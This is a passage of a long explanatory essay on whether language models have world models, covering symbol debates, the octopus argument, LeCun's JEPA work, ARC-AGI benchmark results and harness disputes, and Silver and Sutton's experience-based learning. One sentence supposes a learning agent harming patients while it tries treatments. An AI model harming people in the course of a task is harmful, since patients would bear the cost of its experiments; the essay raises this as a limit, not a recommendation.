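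Others, including David Rumelhart and James McClelland, thought that networks made symbols unnecessary. They said symbolic rules describe thought only roughly, just as "water flows downhill" roughly describes the motion of billions of molecules. Smolensky took a position between the two, arguing that networks approximate symbol systems but do not match them exactly.

In 2025, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues argued that people's ability to combine ideas, produce new ones and learn quickly no longer proves that the mind runs on symbols. These abilities had been some of the best evidence for that view, but modern networks show similar abilities without built-in symbols. The researchers still give symbols an important role in describing the problems that minds have to solve. Networks also learn largely from language and code, which are themselves symbolic systems.

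McCoy and colleagues defend Smolensky's position, replying that symbols also matter inside the networks. They trained a decoder to reconstruct complicated sentences from the vector for the full stop. It reconstructed 71% of them exactly from vectors in the middle of GPT-OSS, and 96% from vectors produced by the equation they were testing. The decoder had never trained on the equation's vectors, so these seem to be a cleaner version of a structure that the model contains in noisy form. This fits Smolensky's view well, though he is one of the researchers and invented this kind of equation.

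The findings partly support Marcus, who has long held that reasoning requires variables, but they count against the idea that engineers have to build the variables in. Marcus could answer that approximate variables are not reliable enough, and the hedgehog errors are evidence for this.

### What a partial world model is

The question of whether language models have world models may not have a simple yes-or-no answer. Liu and colleagues argue that a world model must not only predict accurately but also capture the mechanism that produces what it predicts. By that standard, Kepler did not have a world model of the solar system. It seems more useful to say that he had one he could use to answer questions about the paths of planets but not about the forces on them.

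People's models of the world are partial too. Most people think that San Diego is west of Reno, because California is mostly west of Nevada, but San Diego is farther east. This mistake doesn't mean that they have no mental map of the United States.

In their 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks to reproduce the whole board. The reproduced boards were often wrong but still allowed the correct next moves, so the networks had recovered "enough of" the board for the task they had practised. When given small new tasks that depended on the board, the networks tended to treat different boards as alike if they had the same legal moves. This does not contradict the experiments of Li and colleagues, which showed that a network used its internal board to choose legal moves, because a network can use a representation for one purpose without relying on it when it learns something else.

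Saying that a language model has a world model is therefore informative only if we also say what it can do with that world model. The network trained on shortest routes models Manhattan well enough for a driver who never leaves the route. The network trained on random routes models it well enough for a driver who has to detour around roadworks, but a city planner who wanted to know which streets cross would still need a real map.

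## Whether language is enough without contact with the world

The networks that learned Manhattan's layout from written directions had no contact with the streets themselves. Some critics think every language model has a version of this problem, because it learns about the world only from what people write. They give three independent arguments, based on the nature of meaning, the way the brain separates language from thought, and how much a child learns by looking.

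### The octopus on the telegraph line

The best-known argument about meaning comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on either island, but it is excellent at statistics and gradually learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

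The octopus manages small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks what B thinks. The octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that after messages with similar wording. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail here, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

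Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate by it.
2. A language model's training data contains only the expressions.
3. Nobody can learn a relation between two things from examples of only one of them.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning, however much text it reads.

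"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) treats a language as a set of expressions paired with communicative intents, and defines understanding as recovering the intent from the expression. A language model's training data contains only the expressions. For example, suppose a model reads all the code on the web written in the programming language Java, but never sees what any program does with an input. If asked to run a program, it should fail, because nothing in its data connects the code to the results.

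Bender and Koller accept that their argument has limits. Real collections of Java code include tests that state the correct output for a given input, and a learner that can interpret those tests could learn some of the code's meaning. Photos paired with text could also provide some meaning. The argument therefore applies in full only to systems trained on bare text, so it does not fully apply to Astra, which was trained on a billion images.

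The argument also implies that a system without meaning should eventually give a reply that reveals its lack of understanding, because people keep saying new things and it would have to memorise infinitely many replies. When Bender and Koller told GPT-2 about the bear and the sticks, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" That prediction has held up poorly. GPT-OSS-20b, for instance, can usually predict what a short Python program will output. The web is full of programs printed next to their results, so this success does not refute the argument about bare text, but it does mean that the text developers train models on contains far more than bare form.

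### Whether structure can carry meaning

The premise that nobody can learn a relation from examples of only one side is true of the octopus, but it fails once a learner has examples of both sides, even if they aren't paired. Suppose you have a list of the distances between a thousand towns, with names in a language you can't read, and an unlabelled map of the same towns. You can work out which name belongs to which dot, because only one way of matching them will fit all the distances.

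Bender and Koller deny that something similar could happen with language. They imagine a model that learns from English text and a huge collection of photos, with nothing connecting the two, and they say that it could not tell which part of a photo shows a dog. But if the text and the photos share enough structure, the model might be able to match them as you matched the towns. Bender and Koller discuss a real case of this kind, in which researchers trained translation systems on separate texts in two languages, with no translated sentences. They admit that their conclusion would seem to be in trouble if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, but suggest that accurate translation might not require understanding. If every success can be explained as not requiring understanding, no performance could count against their argument.

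In 2022 Jack Merullo, Louis Castricato and colleagues tested how much structure image networks and language models share. They connected an image network to a language model that had read only text, using a single linear map, which only takes weighted sums of the image network's numbers. They left both networks unchanged, and the language model could then describe pictures. They used captioned pictures to find the map, and the results were better when the image network had also learned from captions. But such a simple map could hardly work unless the language model already organised its concepts somewhat as the image network did.

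Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill challenged the first premise the same year, arguing that much of a word's meaning lies in how it relates to other concepts. A chess piece is a bishop because of how it may move, and someone who has only read the rules knows this as well as someone who has held one. "Debt", "Tuesday" and "prime number" can be understood in a similar way. "Coconut" is harder to explain this way, because part of knowing the word is being able to pick out a coconut.

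The octopus therefore lacks something real, since it could not pick the coconut out of a pile of fruit. But to help with the catapult, it would need to know that rope stretches, that a longer arm throws farther and that coconuts are heavy, and text can state all of this. Bender and Koller say that the quantity of text is irrelevant, which is plausible for picking out coconuts but not for giving advice. Their octopus has read only two people's chat, while language models are trained on text that includes engineering textbooks.

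### Language and thought in the brain

Another argument starts from neuroscience. In a 2024 article in Nature, Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued that language is mainly a tool for communicating thoughts, not for having them. Brain scans show a network of areas, usually in the left hemisphere, that responds when people read, speak or listen to speech. It responds little or not at all when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems or listen to music. Those activities rely mostly on other areas.

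Brain damage provides stronger evidence than brain scans, which show only that an area is active. People with severe aphasia have lost most of their ability to produce and understand language, usually after a stroke. Some can still play chess, do sums and work out cause and effect. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men who could not reliably distinguish sentences like "the man killed the lion" and "the lion killed the man", but who could subtract 13 from 59 and 59 from 13, which also requires understanding order. Other people speak fluently despite serious difficulties with reasoning.

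Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues, including Fedorenko, applied this division to language models in 2024. Formal competence is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, for example that "the keys to the cabinet" takes "are", not "is". Functional competence is using language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. They concluded that models were close to people in formal competence but unreliable in functional competence. They warned against assuming that a model that uses language well also thinks well, or that one that thinks poorly must be poor at language.

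The separation of language and thought in people does not justify some critics' stronger conclusion that a machine that learns from language acquires language without thought. The brain evidence is about which parts of the brain do what in a person. All of those parts contribute to text, because people write down the results of their sums, plans and arguments. Grammar alone would not tell a model which city comes after "The capital of Australia is", so pretraining also rewards functional competence, although a model may acquire it only in part.

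A single network could also develop separate parts for language and reasoning. In 2024, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues used a test from brain research to find units in language models that respond more to sentences than to strings of nonsense words. Switching off those units badly damaged the models' language, while switching off random units did not. They found comparable units for reasoning in some models but not in others. Piantadosi, who co-wrote the Nature article on the brain, has himself defended the idea that language models grasp meaning.

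The neuroscience is still a good reason not to trust fluency, and it fits the history of the models fairly well. Mahowald and colleagues expected functional competence to need more than next-word prediction, such as specialised training or additional modules, and the large gains in mathematics and programming came with reinforcement learning and tools. The aphasia patients also suggest that people can reason without language. If so, the best way to build a reasoning machine may not begin with language.

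### How much a child sees

Yann LeCun thinks the physical world is much harder than language, and that no system will reach human-level intelligence by training on text alone. At Davos in January 2026, he said that language models had succeeded "because language is easy" (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*).

LeCun often supports this with a calculation that compares the text on the internet with what a child sees. He repeated it in a September 2026 keynote, which 雷峰网 published in Chinese as *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*. The public text on the internet is about 30 trillion tokens, at two or three bytes each. A child's eyes are connected to the brain by about 2 million nerve fibres, each carrying roughly one byte a second. The published keynote gives a four-year-old's total waking time as 60,000 hours, but four years contain only about 35,000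 hours. LeCun's usual figure is 16,000, or 11 hours a day.

| | Calculation | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes | 0.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| A four-year-old's vision | 2 million fibres × 1 byte per second × 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ |

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports LeCun's claim that a child learns more about the world by watching than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. The calculation does not establish this. The child receives 1.3 times as many bytes as the model, or 1.9 times if a token takes two bytes, which is a small difference for figures this rough. If anything, the calculation shows that a model already gets about as many bytes as a four-year-old, so any shortage must be in the kind of data.

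Counting bytes also treats them all as equally informative, even though the two eyes send nearly the same picture and that picture changes little from one moment to the next. The comparison reverses when words are counted instead of bytes. *AI Learning Efficiency* calculates that a child who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day would hear 105 million words in four years, and calls even this estimate far too high. LeCun estimates that the internet contains 20 trillion words of text, about 190,000 times as many.

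Children who are blind from birth are a more direct test. They receive almost none of these 10¹⁴ bytes and still grow up generally intelligent, so vision on this scale is not necessary for general intelligence. But blind children do touch things, move around and find out what happens when they act, so their case leaves open whether some contact with the world is necessary.

Video alone is not enough either. According to i-SCOOP's *AMI Labs is betting on world models*, Meta trained V-JEPA 2, a system based on LeCun's ideas, on more than a million hours of video. That is over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, yet V-JEPA 2 cannot do most of what a four-year-old can. The calculation does support the more modest point that developers are running short of text, while the world contains a practically unlimited supply of video.

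### Predicting abstractions instead of pixels

LeCun spent more than ten years trying to make machines learn by predicting video. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he says he was surprised that such a simple form of prediction worked so well for text first. He attributes the difference to the number of possible continuations. There are perhaps 100,000 possible next tokens, few enough to give each a probability. A small greyscale image of 100 × 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits.

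A model can avoid listing them all by predicting a single picture, but the best prediction may then be a picture that never occurs. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, and a pixel on the left will be 1 if the ball goes there and 0 if it doesn't. If the model predicts *x*, its average squared error is ½(1 − *x*)² + ½*x*², which is smallest when *x* is ½. The best prediction is therefore a half-visible ball on both sides. Much of the detail in a video is unpredictable in this way. LeCun's example is a camera filming the corner of a room, where the current frame doesn't show whether somebody is about to walk in.

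His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns each observation *x* into a shorter list of numbers *z*, and a predictor *F* uses the current *z* and an action *a* to predict the next *z*. A simple version of the loss is

‖*F*(*z*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *z*ₜ₊₁‖² + *λR*

The first part is the error in predicting the next *z*. Because training also adjusts the encoder, it can reduce this error by leaving out whatever nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. It could also reduce the error by turning every observation into the same numbers, which would be perfectly predictable but useless. *R* penalises this, and *λ* sets how strongly. LeCun compares the method to the gas law *PV* = *nRT*, which predicts pressure very well without using the position of any molecule.

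A system with a world model can plan by predicting the results of possible actions and choosing those that bring it closest to a goal. LeCun considers such a model essential to intelligence.

LeCun's case against predicting pixels is weaker than his case for abstraction. The number of possible texts is also astronomical, and language models handle this by producing one token at a time. Video generators also have ways to choose one sharp outcome instead of the average. Danijar Hafner of DeepMind disputes LeCun's position in 蒋 (2026), *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, a Chinese overview of the field. Hafner's system Dreamer 4 learned from recordings of people playing Minecraft, then practised inside its own world model until it could mine diamonds, which takes thousands of actions. Hafner says it learns to reproduce pixels but makes its predictions in an abstract form, so a system can do both. Randall Balestriero,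 who works with LeCun on JEPA, says the biggest unknown is how to tell whether the abstractions a system has kept are useful.

### What AMI Labs has shown

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, in Paris. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts its funding at $1.03 billion. The company has no product. Michael Rabbat, who leads its work on world models, said in September that it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

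The clearest result so far for this approach is in *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote. The paper stacks several JEPAs, each predicting twice as far ahead per step as the one below. The top level plans a rough route, and the first state it predicts becomes the goal for the next level down. This repeats until the bottom level, which chooses the actual movements. Long plans then need fewer predictions, which reduces the accumulation of errors that LeCun has long criticised in language models.

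The best demonstration is a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. It reached its goal 18% of the time with one level, 39% with two and 73% with three, but 63% with four. The upper levels dropped the positions of the legs and kept the robot's place in the maze, although nobody had specified which information mattered. This is the kind of abstraction LeCun predicted. In simulations of handling objects, however, the upper levels discarded little. On one of these tasks, pushing a T-shaped block, three levels did badly, probably because the recordings were too short to train them.

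Zhang and colleagues also compared their system with one that had the same levels but used a single set of abstractions for all of them. Theirs succeeded nearly twice as often in the maze, about equally often on two of the other three tasks, and moderately more often on the last. So planning at several time scales helped in general, but separate abstractions helped only on some tasks. They also compared the system's plans with video recordings of a real robot, but the system did not control the robot.

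In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors with up to 8 billion parameters on 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. Prediction error fell predictably as computing power increased, as the loss of language models does, and predictors with lower error planned better. Given a picture of the desired result, the system, which came from Meta, could make a real robot arm grasp, lift and move objects without training for the particular task. Smaller versions often opened the gripper by accident and dropped what they were carrying, while those with 2 billion parameters or more kept it closed.

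French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) counts RoboJEPA among AMI's achievements, but Meta's researchers did the work. One of the senior researchers has since joined AMI. RoboJEPA is still good evidence that LeCun's approach can improve with scale. However, picking up an object is a long way from the housework that LeCun says language models will never lead to.

### Robots, cars and what text leaves out

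LeCun's favourite evidence against language models is that nobody has built machines that can do some everyday physical tasks people learn quickly. In his September keynote he pointed out that a ten-year-old can clear a table and load a dishwasher almost without instruction, and that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours. Companies have billions of hours of recordings of expert drivers, but no "level 5" car, one that can drive itself anywhere a person could. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆* (2026) reports that he said the same in Seoul on 12 October and concluded that there is a huge gap between understanding language and understanding the world.

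The gap is real, but it does not show that learning from text causes it. Robots also need good hands, cheap motors and a very low rate of accidents. Most of the driving systems he describes learned from cameras and other sensors, so they had the contact with the world that language models supposedly lack, but they still fell short. His own approach has not produced a household robot or a level 5 car either.

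Language models are now used in robot control. In 2023 Google DeepMind further trained a model that had learned from web text and images, so that it could output a robot's movements as tokens. In unfamiliar situations this system, RT-2, succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which lacked most of that web training. When asked to pick up "the extinct animal", RT-2 chose a toy dinosaur. Web training enabled it to choose the right object, but it could still make only the movements in its robot data.

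RT-2's results suggest that text helps a model learn facts people write down, such as that glasses break when they fall or that dinosaurs are extinct, but not physical skills. Writers rarely record how hard to grip a wet glass, partly because everyone knows and partly because it is hard to describe. That kind of knowledge has to come from sensors or practice, and a developer can add both to a language model.

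Melanie Mitchell says in 蒋's overview that language models make many mistakes when they reason about maps or physical space. Tests from 2026 give both sides some support. GPT-5.5 failed most of the visual puzzles in the July exam, although its training had included images. In September, Astra, a system with a language model at its centre, got a real car around the cones on its second attempt. This doesn't show that Astra could drive on a road, but it does show that a system nobody had built to drive could deal with a new physical situation after one failure.

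World models may be only one part of what is missing. Mitchell worries that researchers will use the term as a label for every gap between current AI and general intelligence. Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, doubts that making world models larger will reproduce human thought, which also involves reasoning about causes and about other people's minds. LeCun himself treats a world model as one component of an intelligent system, and Bender and Koller wrote in 2020 that language models might well be important components of a system that understands language. World models and language models could complement each other. RoboJEPA, for instance, takes its instructions as a picture of the finished result, so it would need something else to interpret a verbal instruction to put the cup on the shelf.

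## Learning unfamiliar tasks from little experience

GPT-6 Astra needed only two attempts to get a car around a course of cones, but it had already trained on more text than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes. It is a fast learner only if that earlier training doesn't count. Some critics accept that language models have many skills, but object that the models need far too much data to acquire them and stop learning once people start using them.

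### Intelligence as efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce that skill by writing the solution into a program or giving the program practically unlimited practice. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2, for example, beat the world champions in 2019 after playing the equivalent of about 45,000 years against itself.

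Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks. A simplified version of his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knows before it starts on a task, and experience is what it encounters while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how much the situations in the test differ from those the system has practised. Suppose two students get the same mark in a Portuguese exam, but one studied for 50 hours and the other for 500. The first seems to be the more efficient learner, but if she already spoke Spanish, she also started with larger priors.

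In Chollet's measure of intelligence, a language model's pretraining belongs in the denominator whether we call it a prior or experience. He counts only the information relevant to the task, so a model playing a new puzzle game isn't penalised for having read about the French Revolution. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, so he designed a test that needs very little prior knowledge and gives everyone the same few examples.

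### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Each puzzle in that test, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The puzzles assume only basic notions such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds per puzzle.

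Language models' scores on the ARC-AGI benchmark rose slowly at first, from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. In a statement that Willison (2024) reprinted, Chollet said o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model could, although OpenAI had trained it on the benchmark's public puzzles.

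ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but required more steps. People took about five minutes per puzzle. The best entry in that year's public competition scored 24% at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

The foundation suspects that practice accounts for part of this progress. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the successful ones. When the foundation gave Gemini 3 a puzzle as a grid of numbers, the model called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta". Those are the right colours for ARC puzzles, but the prompt mentioned neither colours nor ARC. This is good evidence that Gemini was trained on many such puzzles, but it does not show how much they helped. By Chollet's definition, a score that comes from this kind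 of practice does not demonstrate intelligence.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The screen is a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. A player can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to make each one different from existing games and from the others. Each game's first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Only 25 games are public. ARC Prize uses 55 of the others to test companies' models and keeps the remaining 55 for its competition.

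Nearly 500 members of the public tried candidate games for ARC-AGI-3 in 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people attempted each game once, and the ARC Prize Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation therefore describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, but most people could not solve all of them. The counts for the public games in its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts (42%), and the private games are harder.

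A player's score depends on how many actions each level takes. If *h* is the median number of actions among the people who finished the level, and the model takes *a* actions, its score for the level is

(*h*/*a*)²

where *h*/*a* counts as at most 1.15. Later levels have more weight, and a game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them.

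The game ka59 has two target outlines and two characters that the player can switch between. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly concluded that clicking teleported the active character. The first level was easy enough that Opus still finished it in 37 actions. The second level required matching shapes and pushing things, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

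Opus scored 2.04% for the game. With seven levels weighted from 1 to 7, the first is worth 1/28 of the total, or about 3.6%, so Opus got about 57% of the credit for that level. That implies a human median of about 28 actions:

| Actions taken | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| 28 | 100% |
| 37 | 57% |
| 56 | 25% |
| 140 | 4% |

ARC Prize stops a model at five times the human median, which here would be 140 actions.

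Opus had learned how to finish a level without learning how the game worked. GPT-5.5 often produced the right idea but did not settle on it. Both models also kept mistaking new games for old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted moves on rules that did not apply. These mistakes fit the claim that language models imitate what they have seen.

### From below 1% to 100%

When the test came out, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. Only four months later, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.2%, and in September Astra scored far higher. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for it, 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between moves. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports a similar gap for newer models:

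| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

At maximum effort and with its reasoning preserved, the September version of Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient, because it thought a model might need much more exploration to solve the games. But it found that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they work out a game.

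Cheaper models are still far behind. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Its ability to infer a rule from examples evidently did not carry over to learning a game's rules by playing it.

### The dispute over the harness

The standard harness keeps a model's visible replies between moves but discards its private reasoning, and it drops the oldest moves once the record gets too long. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that this made GPT-5.6 Sol work out the game again at every move, using only its past moves and some brief notes. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other summarises old history instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about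 a sixth as many tokens.

ARC Prize had chosen a minimal harness because a more elaborate one can contain the intelligence of the people who built it. In ARC Prize's early tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied to OpenAI that testers should not use harnesses built for the test but may use general settings available to every customer if they report them clearly. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

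Both the harness and the model made a large difference to Astra's score, so the headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. Constantin is right that many reports unfairly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. But Astra also did far better than Sol under similar conditions. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. When both kept their reasoning, Astra scored 99.9% and Sol scored 38.3%, even though Sol was playing the easier public games.

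Memory between moves affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the harness that preserved its reasoning state, well above its best result in the standard harness.

Preserving the reasoning makes the comparison with people fairer, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking. The standard harness is useful for testing whether a model can record the information it will need later, which it has to do on any task too long for its context window.

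### What the games cost

Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. At the 42% success rate on the public games, that comes to about $35 per completed game, so Astra cost roughly ten times as much. If the price of matching a given score keeps falling about 13-fold a year, the rate Roodman and Bye found on other tests, the difference could disappear within a year.

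ARC Prize also estimates that a person's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent of electricity per game. Astra costs far more, but the comparison is unfair because OpenAI's price covers chips and staff as well as power. Still, the scoring doesn't count thinking between moves. A model that considers thousands of possibilities before each move can use experience very efficiently while wasting a lot of computing power.

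### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It considers Astra a major advance, but it warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Unlike most jobs, the benchmark's games are small, always give the same result for the same action in the same situation, and have levels with a definite end.

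The foundation's worry about practice applies here too, since a developer could train a model on thousands of invented games in the same format. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, so this training would help less, but it could still help.

Preparing for the test can raise scores considerably, as the 2026 competition shows. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard using a single graphics processor. The system is built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open Chinese model. It tries a few actions at a time and records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices rather than any one component. People made those choices with this test in mind, so the score is weaker evidence of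 general ability than Astra's, although the system still had to learn each game for itself.

ARC Prize plans to release a successor, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will test whether systems can come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones.

### Marcus and the symbolic notes

While playing, Astra wrote notes to itself in its own compact notation. In one game, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" stood for changes to two coloured mechanisms. ARC Prize says these notes are in effect a symbolic model of the game, recording where the objects are and how they interact. In July, Claude Opus 5 had similarly turned games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

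Marcus, who has campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, called this "extraordinarily" vindicating. The notes do look much more like what he has advocated than like loose association. But as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, the symbols are text that a neural network learned to write, so, as with the variables in Llama, engineers did not have to build them in. It is also unclear how much Astra relies on the notes, since it did best when it could also use reasoning that nobody outside the company can read.

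Marcus does not think the result shows that Astra is AGI. He thinks the key question is how robust its world models are, and he expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, objects to language models for a more basic reason. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and that predicting the next token is not a goal because it changes nothing in the world. A language model learns what a person would say in a situation, which Sutton thinks is different from learning what would happen. He said that the model also doesn't change when something unexpected happens. He denied that training on text gives a model a useful head start, because without a goal, nothing it has learned can be judged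 right or wrong.

Patel answered that imitation could be the starting point for learning from experience. He cited models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where an answer is clearly right or wrong. Sutton replied that mathematics is a matter of calculation, unlike finding out how the physical world works.

Sutton's description fits base models well but later systems less well. A model that learns by reinforcement to make a program pass its tests has a goal in his sense, since some outcomes are better than others and its training favours the better ones. Astra can also predict what will happen, at least in a small world. When ARC Prize let it write programs while playing a game with guards and patrols, it modelled how the patrols moved and wrote a program to compare its predictions with what it saw.

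Pretraining also seems much more useful than Sutton allows, since without it reinforcement learning on olympiad problems would hardly ever produce a first correct solution. His complaint that models don't change when something unexpected happens is harder to answer. Astra revises its ideas during a game, but its parameters don't change.

### Silver and Sutton's era of experience

In April 2025, Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, proposed an alternative in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect agents to learn mostly from the results of their own actions, over months or years instead of in separate conversations. Rewards would come from measurable effects in the world rather than from people's opinions of a proposed action. For example, a cake recipe would be judged by people who had eaten the cake, because someone who only reads the recipe has to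 guess how good it is.

To keep such a system useful, they suggest that users set its general goal and that the system learn which measurements matter. If a user wants to get fitter, the reward might combine resting heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. The user's later feedback would adjust this combination, for example if the system had made them fitter but miserable.

Silver and Sutton argue that an agent that imitates human reasoning inherits its mistakes. An agent trained to reason from texts written 5,000 years ago might attribute the weather to spirits, and it could correct itself only by testing its ideas against the world. Their best example of progress beyond human data is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated around 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

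AlphaProof also shows the limits of the argument, because it began with a pretrained language model. It could also practice quickly, since a computer can check a proof in seconds. A system learning to treat back pain might wait months for each result, and it could harm patients while it tried different treatments. The proposal is therefore most convincing where a system can gain experience quickly and safely, which is also where language models trained by reinforcement learning have improved most.

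Silver has since left Google DeepMind, and in 2026 he was leading Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build a superintelligence that learns from its own experience instead of from human data. AlphaProof's example doesn't support so broad an aim. AlphaZero learned chess and Go without human games, but it had the exact rules and a clear result at the end of each game.

### Three ways to keep what has been learned

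When people say that language models cannot learn after training, they usually mean that the parameters stay fixed. A system can store what it has learned in other places:

| Where the lesson is | How long it lasts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In the context window | Until the conversation ends or the text drops out | Space is limited |
| In notes or files | Until somebody deletes them | The model has to write down the right thing and find it again |
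| In the parameters | Until later training overwrites it | Learning one thing can damage others |

A model can learn very quickly from context. For example, it can play an invented card game as soon as it has read the rules. Keeping notes lets it use what it has learned over longer periods. Notes work well for facts, such as a customer's preferred delivery day, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words. Someone who forgot everything overnight could keep excellent notes on tennis and still play like a beginner each morning.

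Changing a model's parameters is the closest equivalent to human practice. Several of the best systems for the earlier ARC puzzles did this on a small scale through test-time training. Before the model answers a new puzzle, the software adjusts its parameters using that puzzle's few examples, often with rotated or recoloured copies. In 2024, this method reached 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Frieder's system doesn't change any parameters in response to the games it is tested on, so it has to learn the games entirely through its context and files.

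The difficulty with changing parameters is catastrophic forgetting, where new training destroys old abilities. A tiny network shows why it happens. Suppose the network has two parameters, both equal to 1, and calculates

*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

The network has learned to answer 2 when both inputs are 1. It then trains on a new task, where the inputs are 1 and 0 and the answer should be 3. Because the second input is 0, training changes only the first weight, *w*₁, which rises to 3. The network now gets the new task right but answers 4 on the old one. Weights of 3 and −1 would have solved both tasks, and the network could have found them if it had continued training on the old task alongside the new one.

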